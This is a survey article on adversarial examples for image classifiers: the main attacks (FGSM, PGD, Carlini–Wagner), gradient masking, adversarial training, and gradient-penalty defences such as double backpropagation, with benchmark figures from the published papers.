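# Gradient regularisation, input denoising and network compression as early defences against adversarial examples

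## Adversarial examples, attackers and how a defence is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that a trained classifier mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph. The change is too small for a person to notice, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly now mislabels it, often with high confidence. This matters wherever someone has a motive to cause mistakes, as in malware detection or face recognition. It also suggests that networks with excellent test scores have not learned quite what their developers assumed. Between 2014 and about 2019, researchers tried to stop such attacks by penalising the network's sensitivity to its input, cleaning images with learned denoisers, compressing or randomly altering images, rebuilding them with generative models, adapting techniques meant for shrinking networks, and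 switching off some of the network's activations. Most of these defences seemed strong in their developers' own tests but proved weak or useless when other researchers tested them.

### Definition and distance

The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Write an image as a list $x$ of $m$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $f$ be the classifier and $l$ some wrong label. They looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces that label:

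$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser, which worked on every network and every sample they tried. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy down to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still got 51% of them right, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size. They also found that the examples transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one network often fools another with a different architecture or one trained on separate data.

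Later work mostly turned the problem round, fixing the size of the change in advance and asking whether anything within that size goes wrong. With $c(x)$ for the classifier's label and $c^*(x)$ for the true one, $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ when

$$\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon, \quad x'\in[0,1]^m, \quad c(x')\neq c^*(x).$$

The number $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. This is the untargeted version, in which any wrong label counts as a success. A targeted attack is harder because it has to produce one particular wrong label.

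The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of a change. Two norms dominate the literature. The maximum norm, written $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |x'_i-x_i|$, and it puts no limit on how many pixels change. The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, is $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}$, which allows a big change in a few places or a tiny one everywhere. A third, $L_0$, just counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and say plainly that none is a perfect measure of what people perceive. (Shift a detailed picture sideways by one pixel and it moves a long way in $L_\infty$ or $L_2$, though hardly anyone would notice.)

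The most common budget is $L_\infty$ with $\epsilon=0.031$ on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. This is 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image, so papers also write it as 8/255, 8/256 or simply 8. Changing all 3,072 values by the full amount moves the image by about 1.7 in Euclidean distance. Euclidean budgets are harder to compare across papers, because some, including *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), divide by the number of pixels, which makes their figures much smaller than undivided ones.

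### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows the mechanism with nothing hidden. It computes a score $w^\top x+b$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and picks one of two classes by the sign. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ changes the score by $w^\top\eta$. If no entry of $\eta$ may exceed $\epsilon$ in size, the attacker does best by moving every pixel the full distance in the direction of its weight, $\eta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, and the score then moves by

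$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| .$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that this sum grows with the number of pixels while the budget stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.05, an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move the score by almost 4.8. Random changes of plus or minus 0.031 mostly cancel, and typically move it by less than 0.1. The attacker's effect is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 here, which partly explains why Szegedy and colleagues saw so little damage from noise.

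Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic regression that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on images perturbed by this rule at $\epsilon=0.25$. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, since designers build them from nearly linear parts to make training easy. This claim is less certain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of a network's separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. For deep networks, the linear argument is probably only a rough approximation, though it produces a good attack.

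### The standard attacks

That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Training a network means lowering a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is large when the network with weights $\theta$ gives the true label $y$ a low probability. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the image. The derivative of the loss with respect to the input, the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, gives the direction for each pixel, and FGSM takes one full step:

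$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

This is exactly the worst case for a linear classifier. A deep network's gradient describes only the area near $x$, so one long step can overshoot or go in a poor direction.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big).$$

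Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which for the maximum norm clips every pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the range from 0 to 1. With a Euclidean budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture is based on the networks they studied, and a defence can be built for which it is false.

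The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, where PGD spends a fixed budget. In its Euclidean form, for a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x'=\tfrac12(\tanh w+1).$$

$Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$, the raw score before the network converts scores into probabilities. The second term is positive while another class outscores the target and reaches zero when the target draws level. A positive $\kappa$ makes the search continue until the target leads by a margin. The search runs over $w$ instead of the pixels, and because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every candidate is a valid image. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the label never changes, and if it is too large, the search neglects distance, so Carlini and Wagner find it by repeated bisection.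 Among the seven objectives they compared, the quality of the result varied by a factor of three.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size, an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation, and a random search that uses no gradients. Its settings are the same for every model, and an image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it "widely accepted as a strong, parameter-free evaluation protocol".

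### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence. If the defence uses randomness, the attacker knows how the system makes its random draws but not their results at test time. A transfer attack requires much less knowledge, because the attacker makes adversarial examples on one model and uses them against another. The attacker can also train the first model by querying the second. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) did this to a digit classifier hosted by Amazon. After 800 queries to train a substitute, the hosted model misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial images made on that substitute, with a perturbation budget of 0.3.

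An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fully specified, to exploit how that particular defence works. Running PGD with its usual settings against a new defence is white-box but hardly adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive tests of some kind. They concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, and no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

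A claim of robustness therefore has to state a norm, a budget and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without those conditions, either no experiment could contradict the claim or a trivial one could. The budget matters because a large enough one makes any defence impossible. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon=0.7$, but an attacker who may move each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, so the 70% reflected a weak attack. The norm matters because a network trained to resist small changes to every pixel has only limited resistance to other kinds of change. The attacker's knowledge can also greatly affect the result. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their hardened CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of PGD at the same budget each time. It kept 50.0% accuracy when they used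 its own gradients, 64.2% when the examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they came from a copy with ordinary training.

A claim of robustness should not depend on limiting the attacker's time. As Athalye and colleagues remark, a defence that takes ten seconds per image to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack within a given budget. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark, defines the stricter quantity that people want, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. An attack gives only an upper bound on this stricter quantity, because failing to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, which is often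 far below the true value.

A defence's score also depends on how the results of several attacks are combined. If one attack breaks half the images and another breaks the other half, the model has 50% accuracy against each attack alone, but its robust accuracy is zero. Evaluators should therefore take the most effective attack for each image and then average over the images. Croce and Hein's results for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network show a small effect of this kind. The network correctly classified 44.75%, 44.28%, 44.75% and 53.10% of images under the four attacks in AutoAttack separately, and 44.04% under all four together. Mądry and colleagues had reported 47.04%.

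### Useless gradients

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack all follow gradients, so a defence can score well against them without making the model any safer. For example, a defence might make the model's confidence in the right label change in steps instead of smoothly. The gradient is zero on each step, so the attacks cannot find which way to move the input, but the smallest change that flips the label is the same size as before.

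This is gradient masking: the gradients do not help an attacker, although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Here is a real way to get there. Multiply all of a network's logits by 100. Every decision stays the same, so every adversarial example stays where it was. But a lead of 2 over the runner-up becomes a lead of 200, the computed probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to exactly 0. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence in roughly this state. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and their improved PGD with the usual loss brought that down only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack reached 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective. (The defence's authors had themselves reported 43.17%, so they had not been fooled.)

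Masked gradients can be large. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined a network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that had been trained on single-step adversarial examples. Its gradients were larger on average than an ordinary network's, but the loss curved so sharply around each image that they pointed the wrong way. A single-step attack using the network's own gradients produced an error rate of 26.6%, while the same kind of attack computed on a different, undefended network and transferred to this one produced 36.3%. An attacker with full knowledge of a model should never do worse than one without it, so a higher error rate from the transferred attack is a strong sign of masking.

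The term "gradient masking" comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which gives nearest-neighbour classifiers as an example. They have no gradient to follow, but adversarial examples made on a smoothed version still fool them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a more exact criterion, which is that the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Because this alignment can vary, it makes sense to treat masking as a matter of degree, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes.

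Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients only for masking caused by the design of the defence, not masking that a network learns in training. They distinguish three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a long chain of computation before it classifies, and the derivative becomes too small or grows too large along the way. Attackers can counter shattered gradients with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the forward pass and a smooth substitute on the backward pass. They can counter stochastic gradients with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many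 random draws. For long chains, they can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain, or use BPDA to skip over it.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

One method from these years, adversarial training, has held up under all of these attacks. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, giving clean and perturbed digits equal weight, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The weakness of this version was its reliance on FGSM. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM examples with larger budgets, the networks fitted that narrow set of perturbations and showed no resistance to PGD.

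Their own version starts from the goal and works back to the method:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the average worst-case loss low. In practice, training uses PGD for the inner step, running it against the current weights on each batch of images and then updating the weights on the perturbed images. If the true inner maximum were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed. Because PGD only approximates that maximum, a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

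Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. The CIFAR-10 version used seven PGD steps per batch, each with its own gradient computation, and needed a larger network to work well. Its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, a result Mądry and colleagues called "still far from satisfactory".

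Athalye and colleagues re-evaluated adversarial training in 2018 alongside eight other recent defences, seven of which relied on obfuscated gradients. They could not push adversarial training's accuracy under attack below the original claim, and they measured it at 47% on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=0.031$ in the maximum norm. A rival defence from the same period counts as an improvement in robustness only if it beats that figure at the same $\epsilon$, against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

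## Penalising the gradient with respect to the input

Adversarial training uses adversarial examples that the defender must recompute for every batch. Gradient regularisation aims for the same result without making any. FGSM and PGD succeed because the loss rises steeply in some direction around an image, so gradient regularisation adds a penalty on that steepness to the training objective, which favours weights that make the loss flatter. The method doesn't change the network's design or add work at test time, and a short calculation predicts how much it should help.

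### How far a small change can raise the loss

Close to an image $x$, a first-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss with a linear function of the change $\delta$:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^\top\delta, \qquad g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y).$$

The attacker wants the largest possible $g^\top\delta$ within the budget. Under the maximum norm, this is the linear classifier's problem again with $g$ in place of the weights, so the answer is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, or $\epsilon$ times the $L_1$ norm of the gradient. Under a Euclidean budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality caps the rise at $\epsilon\|g\|_2$, and the attacker reaches the cap by moving straight along the gradient. The general rule is

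$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} g^\top\delta=\epsilon\,\|g\|_q, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is called the dual norm of $\|\cdot\|_p$. A defender who expects a maximum-norm attacker should therefore penalise the $L_1$ norm of the input gradient, and one who expects a Euclidean attacker should penalise its $L_2$ norm.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, also worked out the perturbation that achieves this maximum:

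$$\delta_i=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{1/(p-1)}.$$

As $p$ goes to infinity, the exponent goes to zero and the formula becomes FGSM. At $p=2$ it gives the gradient, scaled to length $\epsilon$. As $p$ approaches 1, the whole perturbation is on the single most sensitive pixel.

If the 3,072 entries of the gradient for a CIFAR-10 image have an average absolute value of 0.01, the $L_1$ norm is 30.72, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the loss by about 0.96. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label, so this rise would reduce a probability of 0.90 to 0.34. With a gradient ten times smaller, the predicted rise is 0.096, and the probability falls only to 0.82.

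Vulnerability also grows with the size of the image, though more slowly than the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues implies. They expected the damage to grow in proportion to the number of inputs $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that designers normally start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, to keep signals at the same scale from layer to layer. The sizes of $d$ such weights therefore add up to a total that grows only as $\sqrt d$. They proved this rate for a wide class of untrained networks, then tested it in trained ones by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256. The enlargement only copied neighbouring pixels and added no information, but after ordinary training the $L_1$ norm of the gradient still grew in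 proportion to $\sqrt d$, and the networks became easier to attack.

### Double backpropagation

The oldest form of the penalty uses the squared Euclidean norm:

$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y)} L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2 .$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to flatness relative to accuracy on the training data. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced this objective in 1991 and named it double backpropagation. They wanted to improve accuracy on new data, long before adversarial images became a concern. According to *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori, 2017), they had to work out the derivatives by hand and stopped at two hidden layers. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori also list several later rediscoveries of the idea, including their own.

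The name refers to the two backward passes in each training step. A forward pass computes the loss, and the first backward pass computes $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input pixels. The software records the operations in both passes. The penalty is the sum of the squared entries of $g$. The second backward pass goes back through all the recorded operations, including those of the first backward pass, to compute the gradient of the loss plus penalty with respect to the weights. The optimiser then updates the weights as usual.

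The second pass is needed because the penalty is itself a derivative, so lowering it takes second derivatives:

$$\nabla_\theta\|g\|_2^2=2\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,g .$$

For a network with a million weights and 3,072 inputs, the matrix in this formula would have about three billion entries. The second pass avoids storing it by computing its product with $g$ directly. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) found that the method took slightly more than twice as long per batch as ordinary training, while their single-step version of adversarial training took about three times as long. They also warned that some software could not compute second derivatives for every operation.

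The Taylor expansion leads to the plain norm, whereas double backpropagation uses its square. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, give a reason for squaring. Suppose the attacker has no fixed limit on the size of the change, but maximises the increase in loss minus a penalty of $\|\delta\|^2/2\tau$, for some constant $\tau$. A step of length $t$ in the best direction increases the loss by $t\|g\|$, where $\|g\|$ is again the dual norm, and incurs a penalty of $t^2/2\tau$. The best length is $\tau\|g\|$, which gives a net gain of $\tau\|g\|^2/2$. Regularising with the squared norm therefore suits an attacker who can make larger changes at a growing penalty, while the plain norm suits one with a hard limit.

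### Penalties on layers and on the full Jacobian

The first researchers to propose a gradient penalty against adversarial examples used approximations of it because, according to *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016), they had trouble differentiating the gradient with respect to the weights. The best known approximation is the Deep Contractive Network, which Gu and Rigazio proposed in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). They had found that an attacker could easily get past a denoising network placed in front of the classifier, and concluded that the classifier itself had to learn to ignore small changes.

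Their penalty applies to the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Computing this was too expensive, so they penalised each layer separately. With $h_0=x$ for the image and $h_j$ for the output of layer $j$, they minimised

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\Big(L+\sum_j\lambda_j\Big\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\Big\|\Big),$$

where the norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so small factors guarantee a small product. The guarantee does not run the other way. One layer can stretch a direction that the next layer shrinks again, which leaves the output no more sensitive, but the layer-wise penalty still charges for the stretching. Gu and Rigazio accepted that their shortcut limits what the network can learn.

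They tested the penalty on four MNIST networks with a version of Szegedy and colleagues' attack, which looks for the smallest change that works. Every adversarial example still succeeded, as expected from an attack with no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the useful measure is how large the changes had to be. On the smallest network, the average distortion, a per-pixel measure of the size of the change, rose from 0.084 to 0.107, while the error rate on clean digits rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. On the other three networks, the distortion rose by between 8% and 17%. The Deep Contractive Network therefore made the attacker's job slightly harder, but adding Gaussian noise at every layer during training, a standard technique, gave much of the same benefit. On one network with an original distortion of 0.087, the penalty raised the distortion to 0.102 and the noise raised it to 0.099, both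 with a clean error of 2.0%.

Later software made the full Jacobian practical, at least for problems with few classes. Computing it takes roughly one backward pass per class, so ten for CIFAR-10 and a thousand for the usual version of ImageNet. Varga and colleagues avoid most of this cost with a random projection. Write $Z(x)$ for the vector of logits and $J$ for its Jacobian, and draw a random vector $r$ with one independent standard normal entry per class. One backward pass from the single number $r^\top Z(x)$ gives $J^\top r$, and on average

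$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top r\|_2^2=\|J\|_F^2 .$$

Penalising the left-hand side on each batch therefore penalises the full Jacobian on average, for the price of double backpropagation.

They also showed how the two kinds of penalty are related. For the usual loss,

$$\nabla_x L=J^\top\big(p(x)-y\big),$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The loss gradient is thus the Jacobian weighted by the network's current error. This has an awkward consequence for double backpropagation. In a two-class network, if the probability of the right class rises from 0.5 to 0.999 while the Jacobian stays the same, the squared penalty shrinks by a factor of 250,000. A network can thus lower the penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming less sensitive to its input. A penalty on the Jacobian of the logits does not have this loophole.

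That may not make the Jacobian penalty a better defence. Varga and colleagues studied accuracy with little training data and did not attack their networks. Double backpropagation was the most accurate method they tried on small subsets of MNIST, and the random projection was the most accurate on reduced CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested a relative of the Jacobian penalty under attack, the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko, which acts on the differences between the gradients of different classes. At higher penalty strengths, it gave a clearly worse balance of accuracy and robustness than penalties on the loss gradient.

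### Equivalence with single-step adversarial training

The Taylor expansion also shows that gradient regularisation and adversarial training are closer than they look. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-perturbed images. For a perturbation $\delta$ that is the worst case to first order,

$$\tfrac12 L(x)+\tfrac12 L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_q .$$

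When $\epsilon$ is small, training with FGSM is nearly the same as adding an $L_1$ penalty of strength $\epsilon/2$ on the input gradient. Training on single-step Euclidean attacks is likewise nearly the same as adding an $L_2$ penalty.

Lyu and colleagues started from the min-max problem that Mądry and colleagues later used. They replaced the loss in the inner problem with its linear approximation and solved that exactly, which gave a gradient penalty. Instead of differentiating the gradient, in practice they trained on the perturbed images, which roughly doubled the training time. With a Euclidean perturbation, the error rate fell from 0.94% to 0.78% on MNIST for a network that ignored the layout of the pixels, and from 12.93% to 12.28% on CIFAR-10 for a small network.

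Their evidence on robustness is much more limited, because they tested it only with Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the MNIST network's error rate was 1.29% with the method and 2.42% without, while the rates on CIFAR-10 were almost the same (16.80% against 16.88%). They also argued that worries about adversarial examples were somewhat overcautious, because random noise hardly ever produces one. That argument is fair for accidental noise but not for attackers, who don't pick perturbations at random.

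Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the equivalence by training many CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with $L_1$ or $L_2$ gradient penalties, single-step adversarial examples in either norm, or seven-step PGD, each at a range of strengths. When they plotted accuracy against vulnerability, the curves for all these methods nearly coincided. Vulnerability followed the average size of the gradient almost exactly, whichever training method they used. The choice of norm also made little difference, because the $L_1$ and $L_2$ norms of the gradient rose and fell together.

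This is good evidence that the first-order picture is right for very small changes. The attacks in this experiment had a budget of 0.005, about a sixth of the usual 8/255, and a linear approximation becomes less accurate farther from the original input. At larger budgets, single-step adversarial training also fails against PGD. The equivalence gives some reason to expect similar trouble from a gradient penalty but does not prove it, because the two methods are no longer approximately equivalent at those budgets.

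Because the penalty acts only at the training images, the loss could be flat there and steep everywhere else. Varga and colleagues reported, from tests on real and synthetic tasks, that ordinary training does not find such solutions and that the flatness helps accuracy on new data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the gradients and found that during training they shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, even in networks trained with PGD. The gap was wider for larger images. Both findings can be true, since a penalty may improve accuracy on new images and still leave the loss much steeper there than on the training set.

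### Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments

Ross and Doshi-Velez brought double backpropagation into the debate about defences. They expected a network with smooth input gradients to be easier to interpret as well as harder to fool. They used three sets of small greyscale images: MNIST, house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), and notMNIST, which contains letters in many typefaces. They trained the same small convolutional network on each set in four ways: with no defence, with double backpropagation, with adversarial training on FGSM examples at $\epsilon=0.3$, and with defensive distillation, a technique borrowed from model compression.

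From the values of $\lambda$ that kept at least 97% of the ordinary accuracy on validation images, they chose the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples transferred from another model. They therefore tuned the defence for transfer attacks, and it did best against them. They made FGSM examples on each of the four networks and tested them on the other three. On all three datasets, the gradient-regularised network resisted examples made on the other networks well. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to $\epsilon=0.3$, the perturbation size used in training, but beyond that the gradient penalty generally did better. A targeted version of FGSM gave similar results.

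Ross and Doshi-Velez remarked briefly, however, that gradient-regularised models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", and added that the resulting images fooled every other network equally well. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), reports that under white-box FGSM, the gradient-regularised networks lost accuracy more slowly than undefended ones but faster than adversarially trained ones.

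This does not look like gradient masking, since transferred examples did less damage than white-box ones. Ross argues that the penalty makes gradients smaller but more informative, so an attacker who follows them needs a larger change but produces an image that fools other models too. If so, the models' impressive resistance to transferred examples depended on the attacker's choice of substitute. An attacker who suspects a gradient penalty can train a substitute with the same penalty, and none of the defended models withstood examples made on such a network. On SVHN, even the combination of gradient regularisation and adversarial training failed against these examples, although it gave the best protection against white-box attacks and ordinary transfers.

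All these accuracy figures come from single-step attacks. For stronger, iterated attacks, Ross and Doshi-Velez stopped reporting accuracy because the altered images often looked more like the attacker's target than like the original. Instead, they ran a study with 11 people. Each person saw 30 altered digits and typed the most and second most plausible labels for each, without knowing the original label. The MNIST images came from an attack that changes one or two pixels at a time, and the SVHN images from repeated small targeted steps. All the images had fooled the network they were made for.

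On MNIST, people read 16.4% of the images made for the gradient-regularised network as the attacker's target digit, against 2.0% for the undefended network and none for the distilled one. On SVHN the shares were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%, in the same order. The researchers also counted a network's mistake as reasonable if the person found the target plausible or could not recognise any digit. By that measure, 41.8% of the gradient-regularised network's mistakes on MNIST were reasonable, against 26.0% of the undefended network's. On SVHN the shares were 81.5% and 63.3%.

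These numbers affect how to score the defence. If an image of a 3 has really turned into an 8, a network that answers 8 has made no mistake, and the image is not an adversarial example. But the study was small, and the differences in reasonable mistakes between the gradient-regularised and undefended networks had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Its networks also had a slightly different gradient penalty from those in the accuracy tests and were trained for much less time. The study did not include adversarially trained networks, so it cannot show whether the effect is specific to gradient regularisation.

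Ross later tried the penalty on CIFAR-10, with a larger network and perturbations of up to 2/255. An $L_1$ penalty protected better against white-box FGSM than an $L_2$ penalty. This agrees with the dual-norm calculation, though Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found the two interchangeable. Ross also found that the penalty can be too strong. On a simple two-dimensional problem, when the penalty far outweighed the ordinary loss, training pushed the network's gradient to zero in places near the edge of the data, and the decision boundary became distorted.

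### Finite differences and larger networks

By 2019, gradient regularisation had a mixed record and had not matched multi-step adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman set out to improve it, starting with a condition for when a small gradient really protects an image. Let $\ell(x)$ be the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the right one, so that $\ell$ is negative while the network is correct. No change of size up to $\epsilon$ can alter the decision if

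$$-\ell(x)-\omega(\epsilon)\;\ge\;\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_q ,$$

where $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest error that the linear approximation can make within that distance. A small gradient is therefore only one of three requirements. The right class also needs a large lead, and the loss must not curve much. If training shrinks the gradient and the lead together, the network is no safer, which is one way to get gradient masking. The quantity $\omega(\epsilon)$ is impossible to compute exactly for a realistic network, and Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, so their bounds are informed guesses and not certificates.

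Their practical contribution was a way to avoid double backpropagation, which they considered too slow for large networks. They first compute the input gradient and scale it to a direction $d$ of length 1. They then take a short step of length $h$ along $d$ and measure how much the loss changes:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell\|_2^2\approx\left(\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\ell$ stands for the training loss. During the weight update the method treats $d$ as a constant, so two ordinary backward passes are enough and no second derivatives appear. For maximum-norm attackers, $d$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, which makes the method an approximate squared $L_1$ penalty. With $h=0.01$, the technique was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST-sized networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. (The 2016 paper on data gradient regularisation had also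 used finite differences in its experiments, according to Varga and colleagues.)

The point $x+hd$ is a single-step adversarial example with a very small perturbation, so the method again comes close to adversarial training. The finite step also helps because, if the loss curves upwards between $x$ and $x+hd$, the measured difference includes the extra rise and training reduces it. An exact gradient penalty does not include this rise.

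Finlay and Oberman tested their defence more thoroughly than earlier work on gradient penalties did. They ran four attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept the result of the most effective attack on each image. The attacks were PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, an attack that uses no gradients, and one that starts its search farther from the original image. The table shows Finlay and Oberman's error rates under maximum-norm attacks, converted to accuracy.

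| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Gradient penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |

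The penalty raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 1% to 41%, and the attack without gradients makes gradient masking a less likely explanation. Adversarial training still did better. Finlay and Oberman put its advantage at about 5%, which fits the network trained at 2/255, but the network trained at 8/255 leads by nearly 13 percentage points when attacked at 8/255. Adversarial training at 2/255 also beat the stronger penalty on clean images and at both attack budgets. The penalty was faster, taking less than half the training time.

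The gradient penalty looked better in Euclidean distance. The average smallest change that fooled the CIFAR-10 network was 0.81 with a strong $L_2$ penalty, against 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.12 with no defence. This comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarially trained networks were trained against maximum-norm attacks. The penalised network also had a higher clean error, 20.3% against 16.3%.

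The speed allowed Finlay and Oberman to train on ImageNet, where they did not have the resources to run multi-step adversarial training for comparison. Training took 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours with no defence. They counted an answer as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses. With the strong penalty, accuracy on clean images fell from 93.1% to 89.7%, and accuracy under attack at 2/255 rose from 9.8% to 47.2%. At 8/255, accuracy under attack rose only from 1.1% to 4.1%.

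## Why flattening the loss at the data points left models open to attack

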